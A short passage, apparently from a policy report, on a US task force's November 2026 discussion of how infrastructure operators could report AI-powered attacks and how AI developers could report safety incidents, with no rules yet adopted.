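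The US government may choose an arrangement before anyone tests these designs. The Super Intelligence Force met on 12 November 2026 and discussed how banks, energy companies and emergency services could report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). It also discussed standards for AI developers to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. It adopted no rule or legal protection for either group. The Force has one subcommittee for incident reporting and another for law enforcement, and developers will want to know what information the two may share.
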